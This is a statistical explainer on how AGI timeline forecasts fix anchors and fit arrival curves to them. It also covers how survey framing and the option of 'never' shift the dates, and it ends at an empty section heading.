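# Calibration anchors in AGI timeline forecasts: how they are set and justified, and whether fixing them presupposes the answer

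## What a timeline forecast is and what an anchor does in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. An AGI timeline forecast gives the probability that such a system will exist by a given date. Survey researchers, forecasting websites, research groups and AI companies publish these forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts had shifted over five years from mid-century towards the near term.

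Each forecast has at least one anchor. An anchor is a number that the forecaster fixes before computing the rest of a timeline forecast, and that the finished forecast must reproduce or pass through.

### Reading an arrival curve

Most timeline forecasts amount to an arrival curve, which gives the probability that AGI has arrived by each date. The curve never falls, since AGI that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2040. It can level off below 100% if the forecast allows that AGI may never arrive.

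Readers can use the curve to find the probability for a given date or the date for a given probability. The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, and the "10% by" year is the date at which it crosses 10%. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a secondary summary, reports that the 1,714 AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 gave a 10% chance of machines that outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without such machines, that will not refute the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance. But the forecast will then imply about a 44% chance by the end of 2047, because 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points lie before that date.

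A single date leaves out most of a forecast's probability curve. In a review of older forecasts, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, read two kinds of figures from each curve, the probability of arrival by a given year and the year by which the probability reaches a given level. Three of the forecasts it reviewed, with figures from 2021 and 2022, come from users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions; Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had built a well-known timeline model; and a model by Tom Davidson based on the history of AI research.

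| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | Median | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2025 | 2039 | 2193 |
| Cotra, personal forecast | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 |
| Davidson's model | 6% | 11% | 20% | 2044 | after 2100 | after 2100 |

The medians of the Metaculus users and of Cotra are one year apart, and anyone who heard only "around 2040" would take the two for the same forecast. Their 90% years are 116 years apart. The Metaculus users left a 17% chance that the century would end without AGI, and Cotra left 3%. (The comparison is a rough one. Epoch AI filled in some values itself by fitting curves to published points, and Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.)

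Ord (2026) also argues, in *Broad Timelines*, that the curve should be wide. He holds that people are unsure when AI will transform the world, and should be, because the evidence does not settle it. In the version Forethought published, he gives two reasons. Informed people disagree so much that a narrow range would mean giving one's peers very little chance of being right, and many of those peers hold broad distributions themselves. The argument addresses how confident anyone should be but leaves open where the middle of the curve belongs.

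The same curve can also be described by its hazard rate, which is the probability that AGI arrives in the next short period, given that it has not arrived already. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper on competition between AI companies, gives an example for AI catastrophe, in which a hazard of 1% a month for a year produces a probability of about 11%. The result is less than 12% because each month's risk counts only if the earlier months passed without the event. If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability is 1 − e^(−H), which is 0.113 when H = 0.12.

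The calculation is the same for AGI. With a constant hazard of 1% a month, the arrival curve reaches 11% after one year, 45% after five, and 50% after about five years and nine months. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up AI research will want a hazard that rises over time, which makes the curve start flat and then steepen.

### Why data alone do not give the curve

AGI has never arrived, so forecasters cannot estimate its timing from past arrivals the way an actuary builds a mortality curve from recorded deaths. For the same reason, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has no resolved forecasts against which to check its methods. It does have records of things that may lead to AGI, such as spending, computing power and test scores, and some seventy years in which AGI did not appear.

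Those seventy years are some evidence about the hazard. Suppose, unrealistically, that it had been constant since 1956, the usual founding date of the field. At 5% a year, the probability of seventy years without success would be only about 3%, so the record is strong evidence against a hazard that high. The probability would be 70% at 0.5% a year and 93% at 0.1%, so the record is only weak evidence for one of these rates over the other. Yet the median wait is about 140 years at 0.5% and almost 700 years at 0.1%, and a forecaster has to choose between the two rates on other grounds.

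Davidson's model makes the choice explicit. His 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, considers only how much effort had gone into AI research and the fact that it had not produced AGI by the end of 2020. He still had to supply subjective probability distributions over how much effort AGI would require. According to a separate summary by Epoch AI, his central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 given that it had not yet arrived, or roughly half a percent a year. Other starting judgements would have produced a different figure from the same history.

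Better data on present systems are not enough to forecast when AGI will arrive either. Forecasters can extend a trend in test scores to any future year, but someone still has to choose which score counts as AGI, because the trend does not determine it.

### Year-probability anchors and threshold anchors

A year-probability anchor directly sets the probability that a milestone will arrive by a given date. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular timeline forecasts, used two in August 2026. His milestone was the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's simulation model, run with his own inputs, gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident, partly because of factors the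 model leaves out, and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

He then reweighted the simulated futures to match his adjusted view, and used them to estimate when still more capable systems would arrive. A rough calculation, taking "nearly 90%" as 90%, shows how much the two numbers change the weights. Futures in which AC comes before 2030 fall from 70% of the total weight to 60%, and those in which it comes between 2030 and 2035 stay at 20%. Those in which it comes after 2035 rise from 10% to 20%, so each of them counts double because of his adjustment rather than anything in the simulation.

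A threshold anchor is the amount of computation or performance that would count as arrival, and the forecaster works out the date from a trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague of Halstead's, supplied one in the same August update. His measure was coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, and he estimated that AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. He put the present uplift at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 (an uplift of 1 means no help) doubles every five months. Growing from an excess of 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in the spring of 2028.

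The group's full model puts the threshold at 32 in the median case. Using 32 in the simple calculation adds only three or four months, because the assumed growth is fast. With slower growth, the same change in the threshold would add more time. A forecast based on a threshold anchor is therefore only as reliable as the trend used with it, and Kokotajlo's figures for present uplift and doubling time were also judgements, based on company surveys and colleagues' opinions.

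### Two meanings of calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely come true. Checking this takes many resolved questions. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus has a good calibration record on short-term questions, but they caution that this does not guarantee accuracy on an event without precedent. To weight the forecasts in its review, Epoch AI had to rely on its own staff's opinions of how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on AGI, because there was no record to consult.

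Modellers also use "calibrate" in a different sense, to mean choosing a model's parameters so that it reproduces given values. Gan, for example, took a 75% probability of catastrophe when development runs at full speed from an AI Futures Project scenario, and set the scale of the hazard in his model so that it would return 75%. He says that such numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The model's output is not evidence that the probability is 75%, because he chose the scale to produce that result.

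In "calibration anchor", "calibration" has the modeller's meaning of fitting, and the anchor is a value to which someone fits the forecast. A curve can pass exactly through its anchors even if its author is badly calibrated as a forecaster. "Calibrated to 50% by 2050" describes only how somebody built the curve, though readers can easily mistake it for a claim about accuracy.

### Fixing a definition and fixing a probability

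Before anyone can score a forecast, its author has to say what would count as arrival. Four milestones recur in the literature.

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone in the surveys of AI researchers that the organisation AI Impacts conducts, means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labor, from the same surveys, means that every occupation is fully automatable, so that machines could carry out the whole job better and more cheaply than human workers.
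- Automated Coder (AC) is the AI Futures Project's milestone for software engineering, described above.
- AGI in the general sense, which Sarma and colleagues adopt, means systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains.

These are different events, and the choice between them can change a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor. The word "AGI" does not by itself specify which event is meant. Metaculus has a "weak" and a "strong" AGI question, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, places the tournament's question between the two in strictness.

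Forecasters also need to state the conditions of their forecasts. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and its forecasters had not all made the same assumption. It then chose to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Such a date will tend to be earlier than one that allows for a slowdown, and a slowdown would not prove it wrong.

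Two people can define a milestone the same way but give it different probabilities, which makes their disagreement testable. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of the same milestone somewhat under 50%. What happens by the end of 2027 will favour one view or the other.

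A forecaster's estimate can also change while the definition stays the same. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months before the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A soft anchor is a starting estimate that the forecaster may revise in this way in response to evidence. A hard anchor is one the forecaster holds fixed whatever happens, and critics complain that a forecast using one assumes its own answer.

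A threshold anchor is an estimate of the level at which a definition is met, and it is easy to confuse with the definition because both seem to specify what counts as arrival. AC is defined by what a company would choose to give up, and 20 is Kokotajlo's estimate of the uplift at which it would make that choice. If engineers at some company work twenty times faster with AI and the company would still rather keep them than the AI, then AC has not arrived and the anchor was wrong. Another measure is the length of task that an AI system can complete, and the AI Futures Project concedes that it is unclear whether any finite length corresponds to AC.

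### The order of work

A forecaster who builds an arrival curve from anchors goes through roughly these steps:

1. Define the milestone and state the conditions, such as whether the forecast allows for a deliberate slowdown.
2. Choose a shape for the curve. This determines how many anchors the forecast needs, since a curve with two free parameters takes two points to pin down.
3. Find values for the anchors. They may come from people's stated beliefs, from historical base rates, from estimates of the computation a human-level system would need, or from the measured performance of current systems. A threshold anchor also needs a trend to turn it into a date.
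4. Ask whether the chosen values already contain the answer that the forecast is supposed to deliver.
5. Move each anchor and recompute, to see how much of the result depends on it, and revise the soft ones as evidence comes in.

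## Drawing a curve through the anchors

To get probabilities for dates other than the anchors, a forecaster picks a formula for the arrival curve and adjusts its parameters until the curve passes through the anchors. A curve with a constant hazard has one parameter, so it needs one anchor. The Weibull, lognormal and gamma curves, common choices for waiting times, have two parameters and need two anchors. With three or more anchors, a two-parameter curve usually cannot pass through them all, so the forecaster has to settle for a close fit.

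As an invented example, suppose someone fixes a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by the end of 2050. Counting from the end of 2026, the anchors are at 4 and 24 years.

### One anchor

With a constant hazard, the formula given earlier for turning a hazard into a probability becomes

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where F(t) is the probability that AGI arrives within t years, λ (lambda) is the hazard per year, and e is the constant 2.718. If the anchor puts the probability at p after t years, then λ = −ln(1 − p)/t, where ln is the natural logarithm. The 2050 anchor gives λ = 0.693/24, or about 2.9% a year.

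That curve reaches 10.9% by the end of 2030, so it almost passes through the other anchor, but only by coincidence. If the forecaster had paired 50% by 2050 with 3% by 2030, no constant hazard would have come close to both.

### Two anchors

The Weibull curve allows the hazard to rise or fall:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/b)^k)

Here b is a number of years that stretches or squeezes the curve, and k sets its shape. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1, and stays constant if k is exactly 1. If the anchors are p₁ at t₁ years and p₂ at t₂ years, then

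k = ln[ln(1 − p₂)/ln(1 − p₁)] / ln(t₂/t₁)

b = t₂ / [−ln(1 − p₂)]^(1/k)

In the invented case, ln(0.5)/ln(0.9) is 6.58 and t₂/t₁ is 6. Dividing the logarithms of these ratios gives k = 1.884/1.792, or 1.05, and b is 34.0 years. At the end of 2040, t is 14 years, so (t/b)^k is 0.393 and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.393), just over 32.5%.

A lognormal curve comes from assuming that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve:

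F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, μ (mu) is the logarithm of the median waiting time, and σ (sigma) sets the spread. To find the parameters, the forecaster looks up z₁ and z₂, the points on the standard bell curve that have shares p₁ and p₂ below them, and computes

σ = (ln t₂ − ln t₁)/(z₂ − z₁)

μ = ln t₂ − σz₂

The 10% point of the bell curve is −1.28 and the 50% point is 0, so μ = ln 24 ≈ 3.18 and σ = 1.79/1.28 ≈ 1.40. For the end of 2040, (ln 14 − 3.18)/1.40 ≈ −0.39, and 35% of the bell curve lies below that.

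The gamma curve, which survey researchers have used most, also has a shape and a scale. When the shape is a whole number, the curve describes the wait for that many breakthroughs in a row, each with the same constant hazard. Two anchors always determine a gamma curve, according to *Parameters and percentiles* (2010), but no simple formula gives its shape and scale, so a computer has to search for them. SAS's *Fit a distribution from quantiles* (2018) sets up the same kind of search for a gamma curve with a median of 4 and a 90th percentile of 8. In the invented case, the search gives a shape of 1.07 and a scale of 31.6 years.

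The table compares these curves with a straight line through the two anchors. Probabilities are for the end of each year.

| Curve | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2100 | Year it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4% | 10% | 30% | 50% | over 100% | 2070 |
| Weibull | 2.4% | 10% | 33% | 50% | 90% | 2102 |
| Gamma | 2.4% | 10% | 33% | 50% | 89% | 2103 |
| Lognormal | 1.2% | 10% | 35% | 50% | 79% | 2170 |

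In 2040, which falls between the anchors, the four curves are at most five percentage points apart. By 2100 the Weibull and lognormal curves are 11 points apart, and they reach 90% almost seventy years apart. The straight line gives no valid probability after 2075, when it passes 100%. Before the first anchor, the Weibull probability for 2027 is twice the lognormal one.

The curves separate because their hazard rates differ. On the Weibull curve, the hazard is about 2.8% a year in 2030 and 3.2% a year in 2100. On the lognormal curve, it peaks at about 3.5% a year in the early 2030s, then falls to 2.4% by 2050 and 1.3% by 2100. Neither anchor is evidence for which pattern is right, so choosing a curve means making an assumption. The lognormal assumes that if AGI has not come by the middle of the century, it is probably a hard problem with a long wait ahead, while the Weibull assumes that the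 hazard will be about the same in 2100 as it was in 2030.

The close agreement in 2040 also depends on assuming that the curve is smooth. The anchors alone guarantee only that the 2040 figure lies between 10% and 50%. A forecaster who expected a burst of investment either to produce AGI by about 2034 or to run out of money would draw a curve that climbs steeply for a few years and then flattens. That curve could pass through both anchors and still be well above 35% in 2040.

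### Three or more anchors

Surveys commonly ask each respondent for three points, such as the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. A gamma curve can match any two of them. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues fitted one to each person's answers by least squares, choosing the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. The resulting curve may miss all three points. Later surveys copied the method.

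*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports one of the later surveys, which received 164 complete responses from people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Its most demanding milestone was a single broadly capable system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. The median answers were 30 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance. The published curve for the group gives 28, 56 and 99 years. The method used to combine the respondents' curves may explain part of the six-year difference in the middle figure, but the plot does not show that the median answer was 50.

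Individual fits can be much worse. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compared answers from the 2023 AI Impacts survey with the gamma curves that earlier analysts had fitted to them. The typical fit was acceptable, but in roughly the worst 15% of cases the curve matched two of the three points well and fitted the third badly. The badly fitted point was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent had given a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%.

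Adamczewski blames the squared gaps. Under least squares, a gap of 5 percentage points counts the same at 50% as at 99%, although moving from 99% to 94% makes failure six times as likely. The same problem appears in the invented case if the forecaster adds a third anchor of 90% by the end of 2060. The Weibull curve through the first two anchors gives only 63% for that date, so no Weibull curve can match all three. The least-squares Weibull curve gives about 0.2%, 50% and 90% for the three dates. It fits the later two anchors but leaves almost no chance of AGI by 2030, which the forecaster believed could well happen.

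His remedy is to minimise a different quantity, the log loss:

−Σ[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

where p is the probability the person stated at a point, q is the fitted probability there, and Σ means adding up over the points. This penalises a curve heavily for turning a modest chance into a negligible one. For the three invented anchors, the Weibull curve with the lowest log loss gives about 7%, 63% and 81%. It misses all three, but it has not discarded any of them.

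Another option is a more flexible curve that passes through every point. Adamczewski prefers this because respondents typed in three numbers and never saw the curve that analysts drew through them. He allows that a strong theory could justify overriding someone's answers. For example, a bell curve would be reasonable if experts thought of a quantity as the sum of many small independent contributions. But he knows of no such argument for AI timelines, and earlier analysts gave no reason for choosing the gamma distribution.

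Once he had combined all the respondents, switching from gamma to his flexible curves made very little difference, as did switching to the log loss or the Weibull. He had some reason to find that the flexible curves matter, since they are proprietary and the software behind them is a paid product. Most of the individual fits had been decent to begin with. The result is reassuring about survey averages, but it doesn't help a forecaster with one set of anchors and one curve, who has no other fits to dilute a bad one.

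### The chance that AGI never arrives

All the formulas above, apart from the straight line, approach 100% if one waits long enough. Someone who thinks that AGI may be impossible, or that people may permanently stop trying to build it, needs a lower ceiling. The usual way to add one is

F(t) = (1 − n) × G(t)

where n is the chance that AGI never arrives and G(t) is the curve for the cases in which it does. Since n is one more free parameter, it needs an anchor of its own.

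Suppose the forecaster in the invented case sets n at 20% and keeps the other two anchors. Dividing those anchors by 0.8 means G must pass through 12.5% by 2030 and 62.5% by 2050, which gives Weibull parameters of k = 1.11 and b = 24.4 years. G reaches 96.8% by 2100, and multiplying by 0.8 lowers the forecast for that year from 90% to about 77%. The 2040 figure stays at 33%. With a lognormal curve, the 2100 figure falls less, from 79% to 71%, because the lognormal already assigned substantial probability to very late arrival.

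The forecaster also has to say whether the anchors already allow for the possibility that AGI never arrives. If that possibility has a 20% chance, and the 10% and 50% anchors were meant as the chances *given that AGI arrives at some point*, then the overall chances are 8% and 40%. On the Weibull curve, this moves the overall median from 2050 to 2060 and makes the chance of AGI by 2100 72%.

Survey researchers have not handled "never" consistently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues let people enter any number of years and treated answers above 5,000 as "never", a threshold they took from an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom. They dropped these answers because they could not fit a curve to them. Fifteen of the 164 respondents answered "never" at least once, and all fifteen did so for both of the 99% milestones. Leaving them out removes the most sceptical people from the sample, so the group appears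 to expect the milestones sooner and with more confidence. If the researchers had instead counted those fifteen as giving no chance at any date, and averaged everyone's probabilities, the curve for either milestone could not have risen above about 91%.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) fitted gamma curves to responses from a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. They conceded that these curves assume the probability eventually reaches 100%, which is strictly speaking false. They suspected that this assumption helped make their group curve too steep, and warned readers to be careful with that curve's far end.

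Asking about "never" in a separate question avoids some of this, but the other questions have to be compatible with the answer. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked when AI systems would have subjective experience, which is a different event from AGI but raises the same difficulty. The US public's median estimate of the chance that it would never happen was 25%, so at least half of that sample put the chance of it ever happening at 75% or less. Yet the version of the survey that asked for years required a date for a 90% chance and did not accept "never". No date could have been right for those people, and the researchers acknowledge that the missing option may have produced answers that were too early.

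The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) splits the question in two. It first asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it does, and the median answers were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. The resulting headline, a median forecast of 2050, is easy to misread. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is only a rough conversion, since it multiplies medians from two separate questions. The remaining 20% also covers AGI after 2100 and a panel that cannot agree, as well as "never".)

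### Where to put the anchors

A forecaster should put anchors at or around the dates that people will want to read off the curve. Epoch AI could not choose its anchors this way when it filled in missing values for its review of forecasts. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written in 2021 that he saw "more than a 10% chance" of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to the last two figures and ignored the first, which was only a lower limit. The curve reaches 10% in 2024 and 24% by 2030. That does not strictly contradict Karnofsky's statement, but someone who believed the curve would probably not have described the chance by 2036 as "more than 10%".

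The late anchors make the early figures so high. Going from 50% to only 67% over the forty years after 2060 requires a hazard that falls over time, and a falling hazard is highest at the start. A Weibull curve through the same two points, counted from the end of 2021, behaves similarly and gives 23% by 2030. If the slow rise after 2060 instead reflects a 25% chance that transformative AI never comes, the Weibull figure for 2030 drops to 17%. This assumption about the far future moves the 2030 forecast by six points because no anchor near 2030 constrains the curve. Epoch AI warned that the extrapolation would fail to capture some important aspects of Karnofsky's beliefs.

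In the invented case, every curve in the table has a median of 2050 because the forecaster fixed it there, so the curves' agreement is not evidence for that date. A dozen more families fitted to the same anchors would also give 2050. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the 50% year stayed close to 2060 under two ways of combining the curves, but this shows only that the choice of method made little difference to that figure. Some of the respondents had been asked for a 50% year directly. Whether 2050 or 2060 is a sensible median depends on how good the judgements behind the anchors were, and for most published forecasts those judgements began as somebody's answer to a question.

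## Asking people for years and probabilities

The most direct way to get a year-probability anchor is to ask people for one. A survey researcher can fix a year and ask how likely AGI is to arrive by then, or fix a probability and ask for the year. Either answer is a point on the respondent's arrival curve, so the choice of question should make no difference. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years, and "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%.

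In practice the choice makes a large difference. The best evidence comes from the AI Impacts surveys of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues randomly divided their respondents into two halves. One half received fixed years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI) and gave a probability for each. The other half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave a number of years for each. Each respondent answered the same type of question throughout the survey.

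Some pollsters ask people to choose a band of dates instead of giving a year or a probability. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on one such survey, which the news site Cybernews ran among 103 AI researchers in October 2026. In it, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The total, 66%, is the share of researchers who thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, not the probability that it will. A person who chose "three to five years" may have been nearly certain, or may have found that band only slightly likelier than the next. Drawing an arrival curve from such answers therefore requires guessing how sure each person was.

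### How far apart the answers are

In the 2023 survey, respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years ahead (about 2040), and those given fixed years put it 34 years ahead (about 2057). The published median of 2047 comes from pooling the two halves, so AI Impacts would have published a different year if it had asked the same population only one type of question.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys had a gap in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues also found one in 2019, although most of their respondents forecast an easier milestone, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Timelines were 57% shorter when their survey fixed probabilities than when it fixed years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same, slightly less than the 17-year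 gap between the two halves of the 2023 sample.

Adamczewski published the median answers for HLMI from before anyone had fitted a curve to them:

| Years ahead | Chance of HLMI, from people who gave years | Chance of HLMI, from people who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | – |
| 10 | – | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | – | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | – |

The two groups can be compared directly only at 20 years, where they are 20 percentage points apart. Fitting a curve to the answers from people who gave years makes the other rows comparable. A Weibull curve through their points at 5 and 20 years (k = 1.36, b = 26.2 years) reaches 91% at 50 years, so it fits all three of their answers. It gives 24% at 10 years and 83% at 40 years, while the people who were given those dates answered 10% and 50%.

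Individuals disagree by more than this. Among people who gave years, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ran from 7 to 50 years. A larger sample makes the average answer more precise, but it doesn't shrink the effect of how the question is asked.

### Tasks and occupations

The AI Impacts surveys also ask about human-level AI under two descriptions, HLMI, which refers to every task, and full automation of labor, which refers to every occupation. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives that survey's medians, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample sizes for all four rounds.

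| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(The 2022 figure for HLMI appears as 2059 in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the first report of that survey.)

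The 2042 figure comes from a survey for which AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where it found respondents. A forecaster who uses 2042 as an anchor in late 2026 is also relying on beliefs from December 2024.

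The gap between the last two milestones is hard to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers are so far apart. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume no major disruption to science. Before the question on full automation of labor, respondents also had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such an occupation may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs.

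The fixed years can also be too early to capture people's 50% points. For full automation of labor, they were 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. Most people in that half of the sample therefore had a 50% point beyond the last date on the form, which had to be estimated from a fitted curve, so the published figure of 2116 is partly an extrapolation. When Adamczewski recomputed the group's curve by the earlier method, it did not reach 80% until 2843.

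He proposes treating the two milestones as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight. Combined with his other changes to the method, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One of his reasons is that people who use the results tend to report only the earlier date. Among 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, he found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the later one.

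The objection to pooling is that respondents may have had two different events in mind, in which case the average, 2073, is a forecast of neither. Adamczewski answers that the survey already pools answers to the fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, which also differ a lot, so anyone who objects to pooling ought to object to that too. He is only moderately confident that pooling tasks and occupations is an improvement. Pooling does at least stop a forecaster from picking whichever of the two dates suits the rest of the model.

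### A tournament and a panel

Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to get more considered answers than surveys do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and related questions. Eighty were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-run questions, and 89 were experts in various fields. They debated in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts, so for distant dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer.

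One question fixed the years 2030, 2050 and 2100, and asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would have affirmed by then that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median answers:

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
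| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

These anchors are now out of date, since the forecasters stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The two groups disagreed much more about the 2020s than about the second half of the century. Converted into average hazard rates, the AI experts' figures imply about 1.2% a year up to 2030 and the superforecasters' about 0.13%, a ninefold difference. For 2050 to 2100, the rates are 2.8% and 2.3%. However, the AI experts' 9% probability by 2030 comes from only five people, and another five could easily have given a different figure.

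After the tournament, many of the same people filled in a survey without prizes or teamwork. The superforecasters now gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, less than they had previously given it by 2050. A stricter definition might explain the drop, because the new question required cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labor, or a comparable transformation.

The survey asked twice for the chance that world economic output in some year would be more than 15% above that of any earlier year. The median expert gave 16% when the deadline was 2070 and 10% when it was 2100. Both questions defined the event the same way, and anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the median for 2100 could not have been lower if each expert had been consistent. The question with the 2070 deadline called the event "transformative AI" and the other described it only as economic growth, which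 may be why some people treated them as different events. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, giving 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since assembled a standing panel, which answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) reports that the panel's definition required AGI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

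The panel's median year of 2050 is conditional on most of its members agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, so its overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, not 50%. A forecaster who mistakenly enters 50% changes the whole curve. With a constant hazard from the end of 2026, the mistake raises the hazard from 2.1% to 2.9% a year.

### Numbers that pull the answer

In psychology, "anchoring" is a bias: when people estimate something they are unsure of, a number they have just seen pulls their estimate towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. This differs from an anchor in a timeline forecast, which the forecaster fixes on purpose, although forecasters can end up using a biased answer as one.

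Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Each participant had to judge whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

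Anchoring on the numbers in the questions might explain the gap between fixed years and fixed probabilities, but the direction of the gap does not fit a simple version of that explanation. Reading "10, 20 and 40 years" should draw people towards dates in the next few decades, if it has any effect, yet the people who read those numbers gave the later forecasts. Perhaps people hesitate to give a high probability to an unprecedented event by any particular date, while those who have to name dates for 50% and 90% keep both within a span of time they can imagine. The survey results do not test this explanation.

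A proper test would keep the type of question the same and change only the years. One group would give probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead and another for 20, 50 and 100, and the analysts would compare the two groups' probabilities for 20 years. Zhang and colleagues came close to running this test by accident. They asked new respondents about 10, 20 and 50 years, and people recontacted from the 2016 survey about 10, 20 and 40. But the two groups also had different definitions of the milestone, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the years.

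Other people's forecasts can also influence an answer. Teams in the 2022 tournament cited outside opinion on both sides of the argument, and some warned that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Taking account of informed opinion is sensible and need not be a bias, but it means that the tournament's figures and those from Metaculus are not independent. A forecaster who averages them as though they were will count some opinions twice.

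### Comparing AGI with a rare event

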